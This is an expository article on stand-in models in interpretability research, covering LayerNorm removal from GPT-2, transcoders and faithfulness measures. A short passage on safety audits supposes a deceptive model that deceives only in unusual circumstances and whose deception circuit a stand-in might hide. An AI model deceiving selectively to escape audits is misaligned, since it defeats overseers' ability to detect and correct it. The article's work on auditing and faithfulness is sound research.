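# Simplified stand-in models in interpretability: testing whether calibration, refusal and other behaviours survive

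## What a stand-in model is and why researchers use one

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. Large language models are too complex to follow from input to output, so researchers often build a simplified version of the original model and study that instead. The simplified version is a stand-in model, also called a proxy, a surrogate or a replacement model in the literature. A stand-in is easier to analyse, but it is a different network, so findings about it apply to the original only where the two are alike. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this "proxy fidelity problem" as an open problem.

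### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From then on every position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. After n blocks, the vector at a position is therefore a sum:

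h = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector, and a₁ and m₁ are the vectors that the first block's attention and MLP layers added.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one, then scores how well the query matches each key. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The weights are called the attention pattern, and they determine how much information the head takes from each position. The information itself is held in a "value" vector at each position. The head uses the weights to mix the value vectors and adds the result to the current position.

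An MLP layer processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the layer's neurons. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

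Before a layer reads the residual stream, LayerNorm rescales it:

LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the vector's entries, while γ and β are learned constants. Heimersheim (2024) explains in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that one can fold the subtraction of the mean and both constants into the weights of neighbouring layers. The division by σ remains because σ differs from one position to the next, so no fixed weight can absorb it. Many newer models use RMSNorm, a variant that skips subtracting the mean but keeps the division.

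The model normalises the final residual-stream vector once more and takes its dot product with one stored vector per token in the vocabulary. Each result is a logit, the token's raw score, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers usually measure the model's quality by cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a body of text. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, report a loss of about 3.10 on web text for GPT-2 Small, the smallest in a family of language models OpenAI released in 2019. That corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 4.5% for the right token. A rise of 0.05 in the loss lowers that probability by about a twentieth.

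### Why causes are hard to trace

Nonlinear steps make a transformer's outputs harder to explain. If every step were linear, researchers could split any logit into contributions from each layer that add up to the full logit, because the residual stream is a sum and a logit is a dot product.

Suppose an attention head contributes 6 units towards the logit for "Paris", and LayerNorm divides the stream by a σ of 2, so the head's share is 3. If an unrelated layer then writes a large vector that raises σ to 4, the head's share falls to 1.5, although its own output hasn't changed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of a change into a direct term, for what the change adds to the stream, and an indirect term, for how it alters the divisor. The indirect term can be nonzero even when the change points in a direction that has no bearing on the answer.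 Baroni and colleagues note that because later layers read the stream through the same kind of division, each component ends up affecting almost every component downstream.

The other nonlinear steps cause similar problems. A ReLU neuron outputs zero below its threshold, so the effect of one input depends on the neuron's other inputs. In attention, changing one key shifts the weights on all the other positions, because the weights must sum to one.

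Many neurons also respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large models is still a hypothesis, and that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Whatever the cause, even a perfectly traced path through such neurons would be hard to interpret, because we could know that a neuron fired without knowing which of its concepts mattered.

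Each simplification removes one of these obstacles. Researchers can remove the division by σ, replace the neurons with units that each stand for roughly one concept (features), or hold the attention pattern fixed. In *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do the last two and also hold σ fixed. In the resulting model, the input to each feature is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, reconstruction errors and the tokens of the prompt, so researchers can again account for each contribution.

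### Three kinds of stand-in

Stand-ins differ in how much of the original they keep and in how many inputs they cover.

A retrained variant is the original model with one type of component removed and the weights adjusted to compensate. The main example is GPT-2 without LayerNorm. Heimersheim replaced LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation with division by a constant, one LayerNorm at a time, while fine-tuning the model on ordinary text. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The attention layers, MLP layers and residual stream keep their structure, and the variant runs on any input. But fine-tuning can change every weight, so no part of the variant is guaranteed to be identical to its counterpart in the original, even if most parts have changed little.

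A model with learned replacement parts keeps the original's other weights unchanged. Researchers replace a layer with a substitute trained to reproduce what it does in a form that is easier to read. The best-known substitute is the transcoder, a wide network with few active units that imitates an MLP layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied it to language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, whose features can write to the MLP outputs of several layers, and call the result a replacement model. It keeps the original's attention layers, which compute their patterns afresh for each input. Researchers can instead replace attention with a sparser or linear form. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues used a simpler method in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), reducing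 the queries and keys of small transformers to a few dimensions or replacing each one with the nearest of a set of typical examples. A model with replacement parts also accepts any input, but the substitutes are imperfect, and an error in an early layer feeds into all the later ones.

A local approximation is valid for one prompt only. Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the divisors in its normalisation steps. They then build a copy, called a local replacement model, in which those recorded numbers are constants and transcoder features replace the MLP layers. Wherever the features don't fully reproduce an MLP output, the researchers add the difference as an error term. The copy's outputs on that prompt therefore match the original's exactly, but this match is not evidence that the features are right, because the construction guarantees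 it. Since the attention patterns are copied from the original, the local replacement model can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the original attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues compare the method to a Taylor approximation, which equals a curve at one point and drifts from it farther away. Many researchers use a milder version that has no transcoders and freezes only the normalisation.

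### Carrying a finding back to the original

Using a stand-in to support a claim about the original model takes two steps. The researcher first shows that something holds in the stand-in, for example that a certain feature causes it to refuse a request. The researcher must then show, or assume, that the stand-in resembles the original in the respect that matters for the claim. Friedman and colleagues state openly that anyone who wants to understand a model by simplifying it must assume the simplified version is a relatively faithful proxy.

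Most of the published effort goes into showing that something holds in the stand-in, because the tools are good at that. It is less certain that the stand-in resembles the original model. When Heimersheim released the first GPT-2 without LayerNorm, he wrote that nobody knew whether insights from it would transfer to the original, though he saw some grounds for optimism. Resemblance matters only for conclusions about the original, and his main goal didn't depend on it. He wanted a full account of any capable language model, and the version without LayerNorm is a language model in its own right.

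How a stand-in must resemble the original model depends on what researchers want to conclude. To predict the original's most likely next word, they only need a stand-in that ranks the same word first. To make claims about how confident the original is, they also need the probabilities to match, and to explain why it produced that word, they need the internal steps to match. Output faithfulness is how closely the stand-in's outputs match the original's, and mechanistic faithfulness is how far the stand-in reaches its outputs by the same internal steps.

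Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses sorting algorithms to explain the difference between output faithfulness and mechanistic faithfulness. Insertion sort takes each item in a list and inserts it in the right place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. Both return the same sorted list for every input, so insertion sort has perfect output faithfulness as a stand-in for merge sort, but anyone who studied it to learn how merge sort works would be misled. Testing more lists would not reveal the difference. Inspecting the memory halfway through would, as would altering one comparison and tracking how later steps change. Ameisen and colleagues measure mechanistic faithfulness with a method similar to the second, in which they perturb both the original model and its stand-in and compare the responses.

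The analogy makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is for transcoders. Olah points out that two sorting programs forced to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably have to be the same program. A transcoder is similarly constrained, because it has to reproduce the original's result at each layer, not just at the end. This still leaves some room for differences, and Olah built a small example in which a transcoder learned a mechanism that the original did not have. He worries that a different mechanism, even one that gives the right results on familiar data, may behave differently on unfamiliar data.

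One test falls between comparing models' outputs and comparing their internal steps, and it needs no access to the internals. Chlenski and colleagues delete one sentence from a prompt and compare how much two models' answers shift. They use pairs of separately trained models, which are less closely related than a stand-in and its original. Across eleven models, pairs that gave the same answer were often influenced by different sentences. The gap between agreement on answers and agreement on influential sentences narrowed when the comparison took the correct answer into account, and it reversed on questions that both models got right.

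Stand-in models have a history in an older branch of explainable AI. In 1995 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented a program that queries a neural network and builds a decision tree to imitate it. They judged the tree by its "fidelity", the percentage of test cases on which it and the network give the same classification, and measured accuracy separately. On heart-disease data the network was right in 84.5% of cases and the tree in 81.8%, and the two agreed in 94.1%. Later work added local surrogates, which imitate a network only near one input. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, show that a surrogate that covers fewer cases can be simpler for the same fidelity. Comparing outputs is still a common way to evaluate surrogates, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate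 explanations, lists 34 references for it. But in experiments on networks that predict numerical values, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates with high fidelity that missed the gains in accuracy that set the network apart from simpler models. Craven and Shavlik's tree has no parts in common with the network, so nobody would mistake it for a picture of the network's insides. Modern stand-ins keep most of the original's structure, which makes claims about mechanism more plausible but also easier to accept without a test.

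A stand-in's resemblance to the original matters more in safety work than in most research, because safety work often concerns rare behaviour. A chatbot refuses only a small share of requests, and a deceptive model might deceive only in unusual circumstances. Suppose that one prompt in ten thousand calls for a refusal, and that a stand-in copies the original everywhere else but never refuses. The two models agree on 99.99% of prompts, but the stand-in is useless for studying refusal. The text used to train a stand-in will usually contain few such prompts, so training does little to correct the error. Friedman and colleagues found that their simplified models followed the originals closely on familiar kinds of input and less closely on new ones. Usually the simplified model did worse than the original, but in some cases it did better. For a safety audit, doing better is the more dangerous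 error, because the stand-in would look safer than the model people use.

Negative findings are the hardest to carry over from a stand-in to the original model. Barez and colleagues give the example of an auditor who searches a stand-in for a "deception circuit", a set of connected components that produces deceptive answers, and finds none. The original may still contain such a circuit, because it may compute the same outputs in a different way. If the auditor had instead found a feature that seemed to cause deception in the stand-in, they would at least have something to look for in the original.

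## Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning

Of the steps in LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β, researchers need to get rid of only the division by σ. For a residual-stream vector x with d entries,

μ = (x₁ + … + x_d)/d

σ = √( ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (x_d − μ)²)/d + ε )

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The next layer multiplies the result by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. Subtracting the mean amounts to multiplying x by a fixed matrix, C, and γ acts as a diagonal matrix, so we can regroup the whole calculation:

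LayerNorm(x)W + b = (1/σ) · x(C · diag(γ) · W) + (βW + b)

Both brackets on the right contain only constants. Computing them once and storing them as the layer's new weights and bias leaves the output unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses similar algebra to rewrite LayerNorm as an RMSNorm with no learned constants.

The factor 1/σ is left over. The vector (5, 1, 5, 1) has a mean of 3 and a σ of 2, so LayerNorm turns it into (1, −1, 1, −1), ignoring γ, β and ε. Doubling the vector to (10, 2, 10, 2) also doubles σ to 4, and the output stays the same. A linear step would have doubled the output, so no fixed matrix can replace the division. If we always divide by 2 instead of σ, the second vector becomes (2, −2, 2, −2). The step is now linear, and the constant divisor can go into the weights with everything else.

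This substitution is reasonable only if σ is usually close to the constant. Heimersheim notes that this is mostly true in GPT-2. The exceptions are the first token of a prompt and the end-of-text token, where σ is much larger.

### The removal procedure

When Heimersheim replaced every σ in GPT-2 Small at once, the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, and fine-tuning could not repair the model. Assigning equal probability to all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, so the model did much worse than chance.

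The likely reason is that errors of scale build up. In the original model, if one layer writes a vector that is too long, the next LayerNorm divides much of the excess away. With constant divisors, the excess reaches the next layer, which receives inputs larger than any it was trained on and may add a larger error. Baroni and colleagues believe this kind of mismatch, between the frozen divisor and the actual σ, caused the collapses they saw during fine-tuning.

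Both studies therefore fine-tune for a few steps after each replacement, so that the loss can recover before the next. Each GPT-2 block has a LayerNorm before its attention layer and another before its MLP layer. The researchers split the first of these in two, because one copy of its output feeds the queries and keys and another feeds the values. With the final LayerNorm before the logits, that makes 37 removals for GPT-2 Small and 145 for GPT-2 XL. For GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues use this schedule:

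1. Fine-tune normally for 20 steps.
2. From step 20, replace the LayerNorms before the MLP layers, from the first block to the last, one every two steps.
3. From step 44, do the same for the queries and keys.
4. From step 68, do the same for the values, one every three steps.
5. At step 104, replace the final LayerNorm.
6. Continue fine-tuning until step 300.

Each step uses about half a million tokens of OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web text OpenAI trained GPT-2 on. The run takes an hour and a half on one GPU. GPT-2 XL takes 800 steps and 26 hours.

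The LayerNorms on the value path come late in the schedule because Heimersheim found that path more sensitive than the query and key path, and Baroni and colleagues saw most of their exploding gradients while removing them. Removing the MLP LayerNorms produces the largest jumps in loss, but the model recovers. In some runs Baroni and colleagues could replace all the MLP LayerNorms at once, or all those for queries and keys, but they always had to space out the removals on the value path.

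Heimersheim's original method failed on the two larger models, where gradients exploded. Baroni and colleagues made two changes. They stopped computing the average σ in advance and instead kept a running average during fine-tuning, which they froze at the moment of each removal. They also added an auxiliary loss, a second quantity for training to reduce alongside the prediction error:

L_aux = λ · average of (σ − σ̂)²

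Here σ is the standard deviation at one position just before the final LayerNorm, and σ̂ is its average over all positions except first tokens and end-of-text tokens. The penalty pushes all positions towards the same σ, so that dividing by a single constant does less harm. Heimersheim had given those tokens a separate constant and removed it at the end, but in the later experiments removing that constant almost always caused a jump in loss from which the model never recovered.

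A newer method drops the one-at-a-time schedule altogether. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, blend the two versions of the step:

output = g · (normal LayerNorm) + (1 − g) · (fixed rescaling)

They lower g smoothly from 1 to 0 in all layers together. This works on all four sizes of GPT-2, so the collapse in Heimersheim's experiment seems to come from making the change suddenly rather than from removing many layers in parallel.

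Kanavalau and colleagues also show that the final LayerNorm keeps the length of the last residual-stream vector from affecting the logits, because it divides that length out. Without this LayerNorm, a longer vector produces larger logits and a more confident prediction. Once the correct token has the largest logit, training can then reduce the loss just by lengthening the vector. To prevent this, they penalise any deviation of σ from a fixed value. The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues falls to zero whenever all positions share the same σ, however large, which may contribute to their models' overconfidence.

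### What removal costs

Heimersheim's best LayerNorm-free GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned on about 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, had a loss of 3.000 on that dataset. As a "vanilla" control, he fine-tuned an ordinary GPT-2 Small for the same number of steps. Its loss was 2.966, so removing LayerNorm raised the loss by 0.034. Both models had a lower loss than the original's 3.095 because fine-tuning on OpenWebText lowers the loss on it. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage, the LayerNorm-free model scored 29.5%, the original 29.6% and the control 30.0%. These scores are so close to the 25% expected from guessing that the test is a weak measure of what removing LayerNorm does to GPT-2 Small.

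Baroni and colleagues ran the same comparison on all four sizes. The table gives their losses and those of the fully LayerNorm-free models that Kanavalau and colleagues made with the gradual method. The Pile is a large collection of varied text, including code and legal documents. The filtered version leaves out passages containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | Test text | Original | Vanilla control | LayerNorm removed in sequence | Cost against control | LayerNorm removed gradually |
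|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | OpenWebText | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | +0.067 | 3.069 |
| Medium | OpenWebText | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | +0.025 | 2.772 |
| Large | OpenWebText | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | +0.014 | 2.623 |
| XL | OpenWebText | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | +0.025 | 2.531 |
| Small | Pile, filtered | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | +0.065 | 2.842 |
| Medium | Pile, filtered | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | +0.063 | 2.619 |
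| Large | Pile, filtered | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | +0.009 | 2.481 |
| XL | Pile, filtered | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | +0.017 | 2.400 |

On OpenWebText every LayerNorm-free model beats its original, and on the filtered Pile every one does worse. Without the control, these results would support opposite conclusions about removing LayerNorm, but fine-tuning explains much of both. On the filtered Pile, the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 Large does worse than the original by 0.081, and the fine-tuned control, which keeps its LayerNorms, does worse by 0.073, so removal accounts for less than 0.01. Baroni and colleagues often quote a gap of 0.03 to 0.1 for this text, but that range includes the effect of fine-tuning because it compares each LayerNorm-free model with the original.

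Baroni and colleagues trained the control without the auxiliary loss, so the remaining difference reflects both the effect of removing LayerNorm and the pressure to equalise σ. Longer fine-tuning lowered the loss of both models but did not narrow the difference.

Removing LayerNorm also increases loss more on unfamiliar text. GPT-2 Large's loss is 0.127 higher than its control's on the unfiltered Pile, compared with 0.009 higher on the filtered version, and a few sequences give GPT-2 XL such extreme losses that its average is meaningless. The gradual method avoids that failure and gives GPT-2 XL a loss of 2.65, which suggests that the removal procedure caused the failure and that models can do without LayerNorm on such text. The unfiltered figures are more relevant to anyone who wants to use one of these models as a stand-in on inputs that include code, odd formatting or anything else that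 OpenWebText lacks.

### Which methods become more accurate

Removing LayerNorm mainly benefits direct logit attribution, a common way of estimating how much one component, such as an attention head, contributes to a token's logit. The component's direct effect is the change in the logit when its output is deleted from the final residual stream and the rest of the stream is left unchanged. Direct logit attribution only approximates this effect, because it divides the component's output by the σ recorded in the normal run, although deleting that output would have changed σ.

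In the earlier example, the head writes 6 units towards "Paris" while σ is 2, so direct logit attribution estimates its effect as 3. If the final stream's total score for "Paris" is 20, the logit is 20/2 = 10. Deleting the head's output lowers the score to 14. If σ also falls to 1.75, the logit becomes 14/1.75 = 8. The head's true direct effect is then 2, so direct logit attribution overstated it by 50%.

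Baroni and colleagues measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences, dividing the average gap between the estimate and the true direct effect by the average size of the effect. The error was 49% in the original model (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%) and 58% in the vanilla control. It had to be zero in the LayerNorm-free model, because with a constant divisor the estimate and the true effect have the same formula. The 49% is more informative because it shows how far off a routine method can be about a single head's contribution in an ordinary model. Heimersheim had argued that the common practice of freezing σ probably doesn't hide important behaviour, because GPT-2 adapts so easily to constant divisors. That may still be true of the model's behaviour as a whole, though not of single heads.

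According to *Model Card for gpt2_noLN*, the released files for Heimersheim's version still contain LayerNorm blocks, with ε set to 10¹². The square root that LayerNorm divides by is then about a million for any input, and a factor of a million in γ cancels it. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, the post that accompanied the release, includes code to undo this trick. It also warns that users of the analysis library TransformerLens should set the model's normalisation type to "None", because otherwise the library function that applies LayerNorm to the separate parts of the residual stream gives wrong results.

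Attribution patching, a second popular method, did not improve. It approximates activation patching, in which researchers run a model on a prompt that leads to a wrong answer, replace one internal activation with its value from a prompt that leads to the right answer, and see how much the output changes. That takes a separate run for every activation. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each activation:

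estimated effect = gradient · (activation on the good prompt − activation on the bad prompt)

Attribution patching's estimate is exact if the rest of the model is linear. LayerNorm was thought to be a major cause of its errors, because lengthening the residual-stream vector doesn't change LayerNorm's output, so the gradient in that direction is zero. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. They patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to be inaccurate. Averaged over layers, attribution patching was no more accurate on the LayerNorm-free model than on the control (a change of −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, where positive means improvement).

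The test covers only one task and the smallest model, but it suggests that most of the error comes from the softmax in attention and the nonlinear functions in the MLP layers. Removing LayerNorm makes the last step from the residual stream to the logits exact, but effects that pass through the later layers are as hard to trace as before.

### What changes inside the model

Removing LayerNorm can change a model's internals even when the loss barely changes. In models with LayerNorm, the residual-stream vector at the first token grows far longer than the others. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium its length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at one early attention layer. In the LayerNorm-free version, it stays between roughly 300 and 500, much like the vectors at other positions. The auxiliary loss encourages this change, but the change also appeared in runs without that loss.

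The long first vector is part of a known mechanism. When attention heads have little information to move, many direct much of their attention to the first token, which is called an attention sink. Baroni and colleagues found that the share of heads giving this token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% in the original model to 45.3% in the LayerNorm-free model. This comparison uses the original model, not the vanilla control, so some of the fall may be due to fine-tuning rather than to removing LayerNorm.

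The sinks mostly survived, even though the unusual length that researchers had thought caused them was gone. The LayerNorm-free model must produce them in some other way, perhaps one that the original also uses in part. A researcher who worked out how sinks arise in the LayerNorm-free model could therefore easily describe a mechanism that matters much less in GPT-2. Confidence neurons, which depend on the final LayerNorm to regulate how sure the model is, stop working altogether in the LayerNorm-free model.

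### Newer models and work from 2026

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed LayerNorm so that an automated solver could prove statements about a circuit. The solver handles linear arithmetic well but struggles with square roots, and LayerNorm divides by one. He started from a model of GPT-2 Small's size with simpler attention and MLP functions, and removed all 25 LayerNorms. The loss on OpenWebText rose by 0.0087. The true increase may be larger, because the removal involved 5,000 extra training steps and there was no control model that kept LayerNorm and received the same training.

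Without the final LayerNorm, each logit is a linear function of the last residual-stream vector. Somani can then calculate how much disturbance an answer y withstands before a rival token t overtakes it:

largest safe change per entry = (logit of y − logit of t) / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁

The model stores the vectors u_y and u_t for the two tokens, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. He proved that a circuit for choosing the right closing quotation mark gave a correct and stable answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. For this proof, he also replaced attention heads with short programs. He states that the proof covers the model he constructed and doesn't establish anything with certainty about the original model.

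Kanavalau and colleagues went slightly beyond GPT-2. They trained small models (up to 30 million parameters) from scratch on simple children's stories, using RMSNorm and other components typical of current language models, and phased out the normalisation during training. The fully normalisation-free versions ended with losses 0.8% to 1.8% above those of ordinary models. Ryabykin, Zhelavskaya and colleagues (2026), in *DaMN*, deleted normalisation layers from image models to save time and energy.

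No one seems to have published a removal of LayerNorm from a chat model or from a large language model of recent design. The first version of the paper by Baroni and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The version for the ICLR 2026 conference, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, limits the claim to the models they tested. Their conference slides list as an open question whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia, a family of open research models.

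Scale is probably a greater obstacle than the type of normalisation. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most language models with public weights since 2023, including the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, use RMSNorm, which keeps LayerNorm's division step. But Kanavalau and colleagues point out that nobody has tested their method on the extreme activations that occur in large modern models, and a constant divisor works worst where σ varies most. Developers also rarely publish their training data, whereas the GPT-2 experiments could use a close copy of GPT-2's.

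After the initial training on web text, developers train chat models to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Removing LayerNorm requires fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on web text could weaken those behaviours even if every LayerNorm stayed in place. A vanilla control would show how much of the damage came from the fine-tuning, but it would not prevent that damage. The existing LayerNorm-free models are all versions of GPT-2, which was never trained to refuse requests, so they can't show whether refusal survives the procedure.

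## Replacing MLP layers with transcoders

Removing LayerNorm doesn't make the MLP layers easier to interpret, because their neurons still respond to several unrelated concepts. A transcoder approximates an MLP layer using features that are easier to interpret. To train one, researchers record the layer's inputs and outputs on a large body of text.

### The per-layer transcoder

A per-layer transcoder has the same form as a simple MLP layer but is much wider. In the version that *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* applied to language models, it computes:

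z = ReLU(E · x + b)

ŷ = D · z + c

Here x is the MLP layer's input vector at one position, ŷ is the transcoder's estimate of the layer's output, and b and c are learned constants. The list z has one entry per feature. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of the matrix E) and a decoder vector (a column of D). The dot product of the encoder vector with x, plus a bias, determines how active the feature is. If the result is negative, the feature contributes nothing. Otherwise, the transcoder adds the feature's decoder vector, scaled by the activation, to its output.

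Training reduces this loss:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ · (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The squared term penalises inaccurate outputs, and the sum penalises feature activity. A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the transcoder easier to read but less accurate. Researchers give the transcoder far more features than the vector x has entries, so that each feature can represent one concept. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether the open Qwen-3 language models choose words in advance, uses transcoders with 163,840 features in every layer.

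Researchers infer what a feature represents from the text on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes or responds to. The tokens that most directly activate one feature in GPT-2 Small include "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably detects Polish and similar surnames. These inferences can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but a plot of its activity over all two-digit additions showed that it responded more narrowly, to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

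### Why not a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, the more established tool for finding features, also has an encoder and a decoder, but it reconstructs its own input. Its features describe what a vector contains at one point in the network, not how an MLP layer turned one vector into another. To trace how a feature before an MLP layer affects one after it, a researcher still has to go through the original neurons, and a single autoencoder feature usually involves a great many of them. A gradient gives the strength of the connection on one input, but that strength changes from input to input as different neurons switch on and off.

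A transcoder takes the place of those neurons. Once the normalisation is held fixed, the direct connection between two features at the same position has a simple form:

contribution of feature i to feature j = zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the decoder vector of the earlier feature and eⱼ is the encoder vector of the later one. The activation zᵢ depends on the prompt, but the dot product does not. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 4 adds 2 to the later feature's input on any prompt.

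In practice, the dot products are less informative than this suggests. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some nonzero connection. Ameisen and colleagues found that, across about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the largest positive connections joined features that were never active together. They therefore work mostly with single prompts, where they can see which connections are in use.

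Transcoders make tracing easier than autoencoders do, and they seem to be just as accurate and readable. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reports a blind examination of 50 random features of each kind, which found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained both kinds on an image generator. At equal sparsity, the transcoders were as accurate as the autoencoders or slightly more accurate in all six comparisons.

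### Cross-layer transcoders

Models often repeat the same work across layers. In many models, the residual-stream vector grows longer as layers add to it, and normalisation shrinks older information relative to newer information. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the model therefore has to keep amplifying information it will need later. Per-layer transcoders represent each round of amplification with a separate feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", these transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

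A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can merge such a path into one step. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, and it can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here a(ℓ) lists the activations of the features that read at layer ℓ, and D(k→ℓ) is the decoder through which features from layer k write to layer ℓ. JumpReLU leaves numbers above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. All layers train together, on a loss with two parts:

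reconstruction = sum over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

sparsity = λ · sum over features of tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The vector y(ℓ) is the original MLP output, dᵢ concatenates all of feature i's decoder vectors, and c is a constant. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts the active features. The plain sum in the per-layer loss keeps growing with the activations, so it shrinks useful activations too.

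The average path from prompt to output for an analogy about capital cities had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to follow, but if the original model really does amplify "Copenhagen" layer by layer, the CLT leaves out part of its mechanism. Researchers need perturbation tests to detect such shortcuts.

CLTs also take a lot of compute to train, because each layer needs a separate decoder for itself and for every later layer. A 36-layer model needs 666 decoder matrices, compared with 36 for per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one data-centre GPU, an H100, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. They still found CLTs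 at least as good as per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because a CLT needs fewer features.

Their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. Their CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. The more capable model was harder to reproduce, even with three times as many features.

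### Running the replacement model

A replacement model runs its attention layers and computes its logits as the original does. At each MLP layer, the transcoder takes over in two steps:

1. Pass the current residual stream, normalised as usual, to the transcoder's encoder to find which features are active.
2. Add together everything that features write to this layer, including features from earlier layers if the transcoder is a CLT. Add the total to the stream in place of the MLP output.

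Layer-by-layer training does not prepare transcoders for this. In training, each encoder receives the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives a stream that earlier transcoders have already altered. If δ is the accumulated change in its input, a per-layer transcoder misses the original MLP output by

TC(x + δ) − MLP(x) = [TC(x) − MLP(x)] + [TC(x + δ) − TC(x)]

Training reduces only the error on clean inputs, TC(x) − MLP(x). The transcoder's output can also change a lot when its input is altered by δ, because its features have thresholds. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1 and an input of 1.05 in the original run, so its activation is 1.05. If δ lowers that input by 0.1, the activation falls to zero. Losing this feature changes the residual stream further, so attention heads compute different queries and keys, and the error carries into all later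 layers. Even with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only about half of the test prompts.

Experiments on images show how the damage grows with the number of layers replaced. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained CLTs on CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. They replaced more and more of the 12 MLP layers that process the image and measured how often CLIP still chose the right label. These are their results, in per cent, for the version of CLIP that divides images into larger patches:

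| Image collection | Original | Last 2 replaced | Last 5 replaced | Last 9 replaced | All 12 replaced | All 12, summary position only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 54.8 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| COCO | 43.1 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 41.3 | 39.1 | 43.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 75.4 | 68.9 | 80.9 |

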